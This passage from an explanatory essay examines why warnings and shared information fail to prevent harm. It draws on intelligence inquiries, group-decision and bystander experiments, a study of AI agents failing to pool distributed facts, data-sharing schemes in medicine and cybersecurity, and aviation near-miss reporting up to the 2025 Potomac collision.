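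Human sources helped to stop about three-quarters of the domestic plots. In January 2006, for example, a group of men took a video to a shop in New Jersey to be copied onto a DVD. An employee saw that it showed them firing what he thought were automatic rifles. He was unsure how serious this was, but decided that judging it was "not my job or decision to make" and called the police the next day. The police got the video to the FBI, which placed two informants in the group, watched the men for 15 months and arrested them when they tried to buy machine guns for an attack on the Fort Dix army base. The tip was valuable because it reached people who had the time, skill and authority to find out what it meant.

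Dahl concluded that agencies usually stop plots by collecting precise new information, and seldom by connecting facts they already hold. But he acknowledged that this study also selects cases by outcome, since it contains only failed attacks. If human sources were also present in three-quarters of successful attacks, their presence in three-quarters of the failed ones would not show whether they help. The FBI had also received tips before the Capitol attack, which was not stopped.

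Some of the successes are also doubtful. Six men from Lackawanna, New York, had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, but they were not planning an attack when the FBI arrested them in 2002. When an informant is involved, it can be hard to know whether the plot would have gone ahead without him. Stanford FSI's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a later project that is better designed for comparing failures with successes, because it covers failed, foiled and completed plots together, 121 in the United States and 314 in allied countries.

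### Faults that the agencies already knew about

In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart examined whether American agencies had acted on warnings about their own weaknesses. She reviewed a dozen major unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before September 11. The studies made more than 500 recommendations, of which 340 concerned the intelligence agencies. The government fully carried out 35 of those 340 and took no action on 268, or almost four in five.

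Only weeks before the September 11 attacks, the FBI received a classified review that gave all 56 of its US field offices failing grades for counterterrorism. The FBI had declared terrorism its top priority in 1998, yet only 6% of its staff were working on it.

This was largely a failure to act. It was also partly a coordination failure, because nobody had the power to move money and staff between agencies to match their priorities. But Zegart's count weights major and minor recommendations equally, and some of the proposals may have been bad. It also doesn't show how many recommendations governments normally carry out. The count is good evidence that the agencies knew of their faults, but weaker evidence that fixing them would have stopped the attacks.

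Joshua Rovner and Austin Long criticised the next round of reform in *The Perils of Shallow Theory*, a journal article about the 9/11 Commission. As the title suggests, they thought the commission's theory of why intelligence fails was too weak to support the changes it proposed. The commission had studied one failure in great detail. That evidence was better suited to describing what had gone wrong than to choosing a remedy, because one failure cannot show whether agencies organised differently would have done better.

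Zegart and Dahl disagree about reorganisation. She blames the agencies' structure, culture and incentives, while he points to the New York arrests as proof that the same agencies could succeed. Both could be right. A badly organised agency may do well for a few months after a shock, but it still has a problem if it only pays attention after a disaster.

### What only an inquiry can find out

Official investigators, unlike outside researchers, can compel testimony and open secret files. According to Zegart, the Pentagon blocked publication of Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor for five years even though all her sources were unclassified. Dahl had to rely on public information, so he could not explain 24 of his 176 cases. Zegart credits the two main September 11 inquiries with establishing what went wrong, although she disagrees with common explanations of why.

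Inquiries also identify decisions that were poor given the information available at the time. NASA's managers turned down pictures of Columbia's wing without checking whether a rescue was possible, and there is no sign that anyone at the CIA confirmed that the FBI knew about Mihdhar's visa. In both cases, checking would have taken little effort relative to the danger, so it would have been sensible even if the shuttle had landed safely or Mihdhar had turned out to be harmless.

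Investigators also study cases where analysts reported a danger that did not exist. Defense Media Network reports that the political scientist Robert Jervis helped examine the American intelligence estimate that wrongly concluded Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

### How to read an inquiry

1. Look for the number of similar warnings that came to nothing. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the correct warning stood out at the time.
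2. Give more weight to emails, minutes and decisions from before the disaster than to what witnesses later say they knew or would have done.
3. Ask what the smallest useful response would have cost. An official who had too little evidence to order an evacuation may still have had enough to make a phone call.
4. Check who wrote the report and what they had to gain. The Israeli army's admission that it had misjudged Hamas is more convincing than a finding that cleared it would have been.
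5. Find out whether "intelligence failure" includes leaders who ignored a correct warning. Dahl's definition does, and the CIA's review *Constructing Cassandra* objects that this will bring intelligence agencies more blame. The CIA has an obvious interest in the matter, but the label can conceal who needed to act differently.
6. Judge the recommendations separately from the account of events. A detailed chronology can be accurate while the proposed remedy remains untested, so look for a place that already had the remedy and see whether it did any better.

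## Experiments on sharing information and heeding warnings

Experiments avoid some of the problems with inquiries. The researcher decides who knows what, and the results include people who succeeded as well as people who failed. Experiments can also test one step at a time, and psychologists have studied whether people pass on facts that only they hold, whether they treat a near miss as a warning, and whether they act when someone else could act instead.

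### Facts that only one person holds

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Each candidate had four bad points, but A had eight good points and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four good and eight neutral, so anyone who saw all the information should have preferred A.

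In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read only part of it, but the four together had all of it. The table shows which members had which points about A and B in one version.

| Group member | Good points of A | Bad points of A | Good points of B | Bad points of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | all 4 | all 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | all 4 | all 4 | 2 |
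| 3 | 5 and 6 | all 4 | all 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 and 8 | all 4 | all 4 | 4 |
| Whole group | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each member saw two good points and four bad points about A, and four good points and one bad point about B. The researchers collected the descriptions before the discussion, but members could still have corrected this impression by telling one another what they remembered. The researchers had warned them in the instructions that other members might have different information.

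Of the 18 groups whose members had all read everything, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups whose information was divided. Discussion mostly strengthened people's initial opinions. In the version in the table, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. All seven groups that chose A despite divided information happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

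Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any point they know. A point that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a point that only one knows has a 30% chance. On average, the group will hear 2.4 good points and 3.0 bad ones about A, and 3.0 good and 1.2 bad about B, so B still looks better even though nobody has deliberately held anything back. Stasser and Titus proposed that people also tend to bring up points in favour of the candidate they already prefer, which adds to the bias.

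A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of such tasks, known as *hidden profiles*. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone knew everything. The figure may be a ratio of odds, because a ratio of probabilities would mean that groups with divided information succeeded at most one time in eight, and even Stasser and Titus's groups did better than that.

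In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what all their members already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Students in experiments often have little at stake, so Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave each characteristic of the candidates a numerical rating and paid people for making the best choice. Their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. This suggests that people weren't simply failing to try, although laboratory payments are small compared with what an official has at stake.

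Sharing every fact might not be enough either. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) studied individuals instead of groups. Most people who began with misleading information still chose wrongly after receiving the rest, because they judged each new fact by how well it fit their first preference. Hidden-profile tasks therefore test two links, passing information on and interpreting it. The June 2001 meeting of CIA and FBI staff in New York broke down at the first link, since the CIA analyst who knew about Mihdhar's visa never mentioned it.

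Disagreement seems to help groups find the right answer. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a choice between four job candidates. Groups whose members all first preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed at first did better, even if none of them had preferred the right one. Stasser and Titus had expected this, but in their experiment only 12% of groups with conflicting information chose A, compared with 24% of those whose information all favoured B. They had about 20 groups of each kind, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the larger study is better evidence.

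Tausczik and Huang studied online discussions among 4 to 32 people and found that larger groups tended to share more facts, but members of medium-sized groups did best.

These experiments don't show how often real institutions face a hidden profile, because the researchers chose shared facts that would mislead the groups. If the unshared facts had pointed the same way as the shared ones, the groups could have chosen correctly without exchanging anything. But a warning that contradicts what everyone believes is the kind of fact that people in a meeting are likely to miss, so a new channel between two organisations needs some way of getting people to raise such warnings.

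### Hidden profiles for AI agents

Groups of AI agents can have the same difficulty. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of agents diagnosing a system failure, where one reads network logs, another hardware sensors and a third software errors. Developers that use agents to sift incident logs rely on them to combine such clues.

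In one task, four agents have to choose between evacuating people over a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. The right answer is the hill. All four agents know that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails, but it also has a driveway. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two hold the clues that rule out the tunnel.

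Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. On a subset of 18 tasks, groups using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 4%. When the researchers automatically put everything each agent knew into its first message, the score rose to 93%. These agents could interpret the facts once they had them, so the groups failed almost entirely because agents didn't share what they knew.

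An instruction to share everything was much less effective, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 47% in a test on three tasks. A more structured discussion worked better. Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, repeated this in a second round, then summarised the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

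Assigning an agent to disagree was less reliable. Putting one such agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's score from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Betts had similar doubts about human devil's advocates.

Much more capable models have since replaced the ones in this study, so its percentages may be out of date. *Consilience* (2026), a later paper on the problem, still considers existing methods only partial solutions. A developer could test its own system by planting a known fault and spreading the clues across several logs, and the structured discussion is easy enough to try in any case.

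### When a near miss reassures people

Even when a report reaches its reader, it can leave them less worried than before. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, even though luck had played a part in the near miss. They rated the manager clearly lower only after a failure.

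Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, two groups read the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

A narrow escape can justify a little reassurance. Suppose an engineer thinks that a fault leads to disaster either 10% or 40% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The average risk is 25%. After the fault occurs once without a disaster, the 10% figure becomes somewhat more likely, and the average falls to 22%. That will rarely be enough to change a decision. If the engineer already knows that the figure is 40%, one escape is no reason to lower it.

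The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. Dillon, writing for PreventionWeb, calls the first kind "resilient" near misses and the second kind "vulnerable" ones. In one of her examples, a house escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to be, and the owner might conclude either that the house is safe or that only the trees saved it.

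The wording of a report can encourage either view. In the invented hospital, a nurse might write that a pump ran too fast after a battery change and the patient was unharmed. A colleague might write that the patient was unharmed only because someone happened to be standing by the bed. Both accounts are true, but the second shows that the next patient could be harmed. Near-miss forms should therefore include questions about what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again.

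Expertise does not seem to remove the problem. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes flood and hurricane research by the same three authors, in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. The priorities of an organisation's leaders may matter more. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Peter Madsen's study of NASA's safety climate after the Columbia accident. He found that people there recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the significance of the project was stressed.

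### Waiting for someone else to act

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the smoke-filled room experiment. They asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent and watched the students for up to six minutes.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of 24 students |
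| Three students | 38% of 8 groups |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of 10 students |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of the groups. The observed 38% is imprecise because there were only eight groups, but it is far below 98%.

Students who did not report the smoke generally said they had decided it was harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each could see the others sitting calmly and took this as a sign that nothing was wrong. They therefore failed to act largely because they misinterpreted the smoke, although people often cite the experiment as an example of shirking.

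A second experiment removed that cue. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Some believed they alone could hear it, while others believed one or four other people could too. Nobody could see how anyone else was reacting. Among those who thought they were alone, 85% reported the emergency before the sound of the seizure ended. That share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and 31% among those who thought four were. Because other people's calm could not have misled the students, this result is better evidence that people feel less responsible when they think others share the responsibility.

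Each listener was less likely to report the emergency when there were more listeners, but the person in trouble would have been no worse off. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting, and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 84%. With two listeners at 62% each, it is 86%, and with one it is 85%. This is close to Cheng's model of several people checking for the same error, in which each person checks less carefully, by just enough to cancel the benefit of having more checkers. In the smoke-filled room, where students could watch one another do nothing, groups of three were less likely to report the smoke than a student alone.

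Later research suggests that the effect is smaller when the danger is obvious. In a 2011 meta-analysis of experiments with more than 7,700 participants, Peter Fischer and colleagues confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. Skeptoid describes a 2019 study of video recordings of real conflicts in public places, in which at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, most often when the most people were around. A fight is also easier to recognize as dangerous than smoke that might be steam. The 2019 result is consistent with the seizure experiment, because each person in a crowd can be less likely to help while the crowd as a whole is more likely to include someone who does.

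Early warnings are usually ambiguous, more like smoke than a fight. An office that sees no reaction from the other recipients may conclude that a warning is unimportant, and the others may have concluded the same thing for the same reason. The sender can reduce this risk by explaining the danger and naming one recipient who has to reply. Fifty to 60 people read the CIA's cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi, but none of them had been named as the person who had to reply.

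The students had only minutes to decide, and most were among strangers. Officials usually have time to call one another and ask who is responding. The agencies in Southport had more than four years after the boy's attack at his old school, but never settled which of them was in charge.

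## Sharing schemes and reporting systems whose results were measured

Some governments have introduced sharing schemes in certain cities or states before others, so researchers can check whether real harm fell more in the places with the scheme than in those without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once, such as a recession, but not the effect of anything else that changed at the same time only in the places with the scheme.

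### Violence that the police did not know about

In Cardiff, Wales, the police were unaware of half to two-thirds of the violence that put people in hospital, according to *Matching study using health and police datasets for characterising interpersonal violence*. Some victims did not report the violence because they feared reprisals, did not want their own conduct investigated, or did not expect the police to act. The hospital therefore had information that the police lacked and could use.

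Emergency department staff began asking patients injured in violence where and when they were attacked and with what weapon. The hospital removed the names and passed the rest to a group that included the police and the city council. The group used the data to change patrol routes, put pressure on particular bars and improve the streets around them.

*Effectiveness of anonymised information sharing and use* (Florence, Shepherd and colleagues, 2011) compared Cardiff with 14 English and Welsh cities that the government considered most similar to it. The table shows monthly rates per 100,000 people before the sharing began and in the 51 months after.

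| | Cardiff before | Cardiff after | Other cities before | Other cities after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for violence | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Woundings recorded by police | 54 | 82 | 54 | 114 |
| Less serious assaults recorded by police | 15 | 20 | 42 | 33 |

After adjustment for other differences, admissions in Cardiff were 42% lower than expected from the trend elsewhere, and woundings were 32% lower. Admissions are the better measure because they do not depend on whether a victim goes to the police. The increase in less serious assaults may mean that officers reached fights earlier or recorded more of them.

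The main weakness is that only one city had the scheme, so anything else Cardiff did in those years could have contributed. Cardiff also started with more admissions than the other cities, and an unusually high rate often falls without any intervention. But that would have brought Cardiff closer to the other cities, and Cardiff ended well below them. Jonathan Shepherd, the surgeon who developed the scheme, also helped evaluate it.

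*An economic evaluation of anonymised information sharing* (Florence and colleagues, 2014) estimated that each pound spent on the scheme saved the health service £14.80 and the criminal justice system £19.10. These figures assume that the sharing caused the whole difference between Cardiff and the other cities.

Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. FORRT's database lists one replication, marked successful, but that study showed only that hospitals and police in the south-eastern United States could run such a scheme. In Cambridge, Boyle and colleagues (2013) reported fewer assault patients after a hospital began sharing data without support from a university team. Cardiff's hospital still shares its data, according to *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Emergency Department–Based Violence Intervention Programs*. Since 2019 the hospital has also had a team that works directly with injured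 patients, which makes it harder to tell what the sharing contributes now.

### Telling people that their data had been stolen

Every US state requires companies to tell people when a breach may have exposed their personal data. Customers who are warned can cancel a card or watch their accounts, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send an embarrassing notice. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the threat to a company's reputation as the primary mechanism. If that is right, the laws could work even if every customer ignored the notice.

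US states passed data breach disclosure laws at different times. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used these differences in timing and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier version of the study, covering 2002 to 2007, had found a 2% reduction.

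The estimate is not very secure, because it tripled when researchers revised the analysis and added two years of data. The complaints are also an imperfect measure. A letter about a breach may prompt people to notice and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. The laws' possible effect was also limited, because corporate breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known.

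The laws also differ in ways that an average hides. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a later study that separates them by whether companies must also tell a regulator, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before anyone has to be told. A customer who is told of a breach can only protect their own account, but a regulator that receives reports from many companies can notice a pattern and demand repairs.

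### Databases that doctors could ignore

The best evidence on the difference between having information and using it comes from American attempts to limit the misuse of opioid painkillers. A patient who wants more than any one doctor would prescribe can go to several, a practice called doctor shopping. Each doctor sees one ordinary request, so only someone who can see all the prescriptions can spot the pattern.

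Nearly every state therefore set up a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database in which pharmacies record each sale of a controlled drug. At first, most states let doctors decide whether to consult it, and few did. A year after Florida's database opened, fewer than one in ten physicians in the state had created a login. Some states then passed "must access" laws, which required doctors to check a patient's record before prescribing.

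Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, compared prescription databases that doctors could choose to check with those they had to check. They used a 5% sample of people with drug coverage under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans, from 2007 to 2013. During this period, seventeen states introduced a database without a duty to check it, and ten introduced a duty. Nine of those ten already had a database, so the law changed only whether doctors had to use information already available to them.

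The seventeen databases without a duty did not reduce misuse. The duty to look had the following effects compared with other states.

| Measure over six months, among patients taking opioids | Change under a duty to look |
|---|---|
| Used five or more pharmacies | −16% |
| Made four or more visits as a new patient | −14% |
| Used five or more prescribers | −8% |
| Had overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | −6% |
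| Obtained more than seven months' supply | −5%, less certain |
| Averaged a very high daily dose | No change |
| Suffered an opioid poisoning | No clear change |

Use of the databases rose sharply when checking them became compulsory. In New York, searches rose from fewer than 400 a day to more than 40,000. The requirement had no effect on prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, which suggests that these states were not simply cutting back on medicines in general. Leaving out any one of the ten states also changed the results little.

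The percentages are relative changes in fairly rare behaviour. About 2.3% of opioid patients used five or more prescribers in six months, so a fall of 8% means roughly two fewer such patients per thousand opioid patients. The effects were larger among people who had shopped for doctors before, and the share of them using five or more pharmacies fell by about a quarter.

Three states required a check only when the doctor already suspected misuse, while five required one for nearly all patients. The broader laws had more effect on the quantity of drugs that patients obtained. A rule that depends on suspicion has the same defect as NASA's handling of the request for pictures of Columbia's wing, because people may need the information before they can become suspicious.

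Where doctors had to check the database, some patients got around the requirement by getting more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, whose databases often did not share records. This result is less certain than the others. A third of the patients with very large supplies had only one prescriber, who presumably already knew how much they were taking and would have learned nothing new from the database.

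### How much of the effect was information

Looking up a patient's record takes time, and a busy doctor might avoid the search by not prescribing the drug. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) separated the effect of this hassle from the effect of the information in the record. It studied Kentucky, which began requiring prescribers to check the database in July 2012. Within a few months, the share of eligible prescribers registered with the database rose from about 33% to almost 95%. The chance that a patient left an emergency department with an opioid prescription fell by about a fifth.

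The method compares patients with and without a recent opioid prescription. Suppose, as an invented example, that the duty to check the record leads to 4 fewer prescriptions per 100 patients with no recent opioids, and 7 fewer per 100 patients with some. A record that shows no recent opioids gives a doctor no reason to refuse, so the hassle of checking must explain the drop of 4. If the hassle deters doctors equally in both groups, it also explains 4 of the 7, and the information in the record explains the other 3.

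With the real data, hassle accounted for 69% of the fall in prescribing and information for 31%. This split assumes equal deterrence, which the researchers made more plausible by comparing patients with similar diagnoses. The data also come from one state, one large insurer and emergency departments, where doctors are short of time and rarely know their patients, so family doctors might respond differently.

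The hassle still did some good. Among patients with no recent opioids, prescribing fell a lot for conditions such as low back pain, which doctors should usually treat without opioids, but did not change for fractures and other conditions that clearly call for them. Doctors apparently went to the trouble when they thought the drug was worth it.

A duty to consult information can change behaviour even if the information is worth little, so the success of the "must access" laws does not prove that a fact was missing. Buchmueller and Carey's figures suggest that the records did matter for doctor shoppers, because the share of patients taking any opioids fell by only 2.4%, much less than the share using many prescribers or pharmacies. But a state that makes its database quicker to search could lose part of the benefit.

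A legal duty to check shared information also doesn't guarantee that people will check it. Minnesota requires doctors to search its prescription monitoring database before most opioid prescriptions but has little power to enforce the rule. Sacarny, Williamson and colleagues (2023), in *Prescription drug monitoring program use by opioid prescribers*, found that four in ten opioid prescribers there made no searches in six months.

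The state then tried reminding clinicians by email. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing* (Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two such emails among 7,872 clinicians. Within 60 days, 38% of clinicians whose email described their legal duty had taken a step the emails asked for, such as opening an account or searching, compared with 26% of those whose email stressed the benefits to patients and 12% of those who got neither. Prescribing did not change in any group.

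That result is weak evidence against the databases, because the legal email added an average of only about 0.6 searches per clinician in two months, which could hardly have changed prescribing much. But the result does show that a regulator could report a large rise in registrations without having changed any treatment.

Two other trials sent information straight to prescribers. *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain* summarises one, in which researchers identified 754 patients who had used at least three prescribers and three pharmacies within three months. For half of these patients, they sent the records to the prescribers, with advice on reducing the risk. Over a year, the number of prescribers those patients used fell by 24% and their opioid prescriptions fell by 15%, larger falls than in the comparison group. The trial did not measure overdoses.

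In the other trial, *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing* (Doctor, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), 541 clinicians in Los Angeles County received the same warning by letter, but some letters also prompted them to plan what they would do if a particular situation arose. The prompts reduced the quantity of opioids prescribed by a further 13%. Since both groups had the same warning, the difference must come from the later steps of deciding and acting.

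### Fewer prescriptions, but perhaps not fewer deaths

Doctors' decisions are only an intermediate result. Poisonings were so rare in Buchmueller and Carey's sample, at about 530 every six months nationwide, that the study might have missed a modest fall. Studies of overdose deaths have reached different conclusions. Several early ones found that requiring doctors to check prescription records reduced these deaths, at least those from prescription opioids.

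Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, found the opposite for 2013 to 2020. Counties in states with a duty had 11% more overdose deaths than expected without one, and the increase was largest among Hispanic people, at 24%. Deaths from commonly prescribed opioids, such as oxycodone, did not clearly change overall.

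One explanation is that people who could no longer get pills turned to heroin or illegally made fentanyl, which are more dangerous. Another is that fentanyl arrived earlier in some states, and those states were also more likely to adopt a duty. The study adjusted for other laws and local conditions but could not fully rule out this second explanation. The evidence is clear that the duty to look made doctors use the information, but less convincing that it saved lives. In later years, the duty may have caused some deaths.

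### Records of people who may not buy guns

Gun dealers, unlike doctors, have no choice about how to respond to a disqualifying record like the one at issue in the Sutherland Springs case. *Preventing Gun Violence Involving People with Serious Mental Illness* (Swanson, Robertson and colleagues, 2013) studied about 23,000 people in Connecticut between 2002 and 2009 to find out how much violence such records prevent. In 2007, the state began sending the FBI's system mental-health records that bar people from buying guns.

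Violent crime then fell more among people whom these records disqualified than among other patients. But the disqualified people were a small minority of the sample, and most of its violent crime involved people whom the new records did not affect, so the total changed little. The study also counted violent crimes committed without a gun, and it had no data on who had tried to buy a gun. Sharing seems to have worked for the people it covered, but a state would need records that identify more of the people who are dangerous to reduce violence by a large amount.

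### When everyone has to report

American states require teachers, doctors and similar professionals to report suspected child abuse, and some require it of every adult. *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared the two groups of states using national data from 2013 and found that those with a universal duty did not confirm more cases of physical abuse.

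This is roughly what the crying-wolf model predicts when a penalty for silence encourages people to report weak suspicions. However, the comparison covers only one year, and states that adopt a universal duty may differ from the rest in other ways. The number of confirmed cases also depends on how many investigators a state has. If they can properly investigate only a fixed number of cases, extra reports cannot raise the number confirmed, even when some of them are good.

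### Machines that send warnings to machines

In 2015 Congress passed a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks. The government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then built Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary service. Participants' computers exchange "indicators" of an attack, such as the internet address it came from, so that after one participant is attacked, the others can protect themselves.

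The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has reviewed the service every two years. In 2024 it found that participation had dropped to the lowest level since 2017, The Record reported. The figures below come from its 2025 review, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
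|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators shared is a poor measure of the health of CISA's threat-sharing service. The number collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, left the service. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity company joined and supplied over 8 million, without which the total would have been about 2 million. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* attributes the loss of participants partly to a lack of outreach.

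Quality had been a problem even when participation was high. In 2019 and 2020 the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024). A security team cannot learn from an address alone who is attacking, what the attacker wants or how confident the sender is. A team that blocks every address on a list of millions will also block some legitimate customers.

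These reviews show that organisations lost interest in the service, but none measured whether participants suffered fewer attacks, so it may still have protected those who used it. For the latest review, the inspectors asked 135 participants for their views. Ten replied, and those the inspectors interviewed found the service useful. It costs about $1 million a month, or around $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. Nobody has counted the attacks it stops, so we don't know whether it is good value.

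The legal protections are still in force, although much of the participation has ended. Congress extended them until 11 December 2026 under a stopgap measure, and banks, utilities and other industries want them to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Fear of lawsuits is a real obstacle to sharing, but removing it does not give recipients the staff or context they need to respond.

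### How aviation learned from near misses

People who design reporting systems in other fields usually take aviation as their model. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, after its crew misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

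The problem was simply missing information, so a reporting system was a suitable remedy. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Analysts with aviation expertise may phone the sender for details, then remove anything that identifies the sender and send out alerts about hazards. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty.

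Airlines later added their own reporting programmes and began pooling flight data. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a government-industry partnership that uses such data to choose safety measures, says its work, along with new aircraft and regulations, reduced the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 83% between 1998 and 2008. There is no comparison group, and cockpit warnings about collisions and terrain also improved over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reports. The number of voluntary reports doesn't measure danger directly either, because it may rise when there are more incidents or when people are more willing to report them.

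### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, blamed failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Army (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

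The helicopter was on a published route that passed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. Investigators searched existing safety data and found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 390 times a month. In 85 of these events, about two a month, the aircraft were extremely close, FLYING reported. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system, according to FlightGlobal.

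People had reported the danger in other ways too. On 24 May 2013, a regional jet circling to land on the same runway broke off its approach and narrowly missed a helicopter at the same spot, according to The Air Current. The NTSB found in its final report that the FAA had failed to act on data and repeated warnings of a growing risk (AVweb, *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*). The board's statement of probable cause lists the placement of the route, the failure to review routes and data regularly, and the "failure to act on recommendations" about the risk (FLYING, *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*).

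These are separate breakdowns. Nobody was regularly using the stored data to assess this route, which is an interpretation failure. When people did assess it and recommended changes, the FAA did not adopt them, which is a failure to act. Another report of a close approach would only have added to the thousands already stored.

Counting the close events took work. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that the first estimates conflicted with later ones. The investigators formed a special group to establish what data existed, who could see them and how people had used them before the accident. An official who looked at the database in 2024 might not have found the total of 15,214 already calculated.

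The figure also looks more significant in hindsight than it was. Pilots near this airport often flew close together while keeping each other in sight, so most of the events would have seemed routine. To judge the figure fairly, we would need the same count for other busy airports. The 2013 near collision and the rejected recommendations are stronger evidence because they concern this particular danger.

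A fairly easy fix was also available. In March 2025 the NTSB recommended banning helicopters from that stretch of the route whenever airliners were using the runway, and the FAA closed it to most helicopter traffic within days, which it could have done years earlier. The collision shows that a system can be very good at collecting near misses while nobody is responsible for deciding when there have been too many. It does not show that confidential reporting fails, since the near misses had been reported.

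### Hospitals that copied the forms

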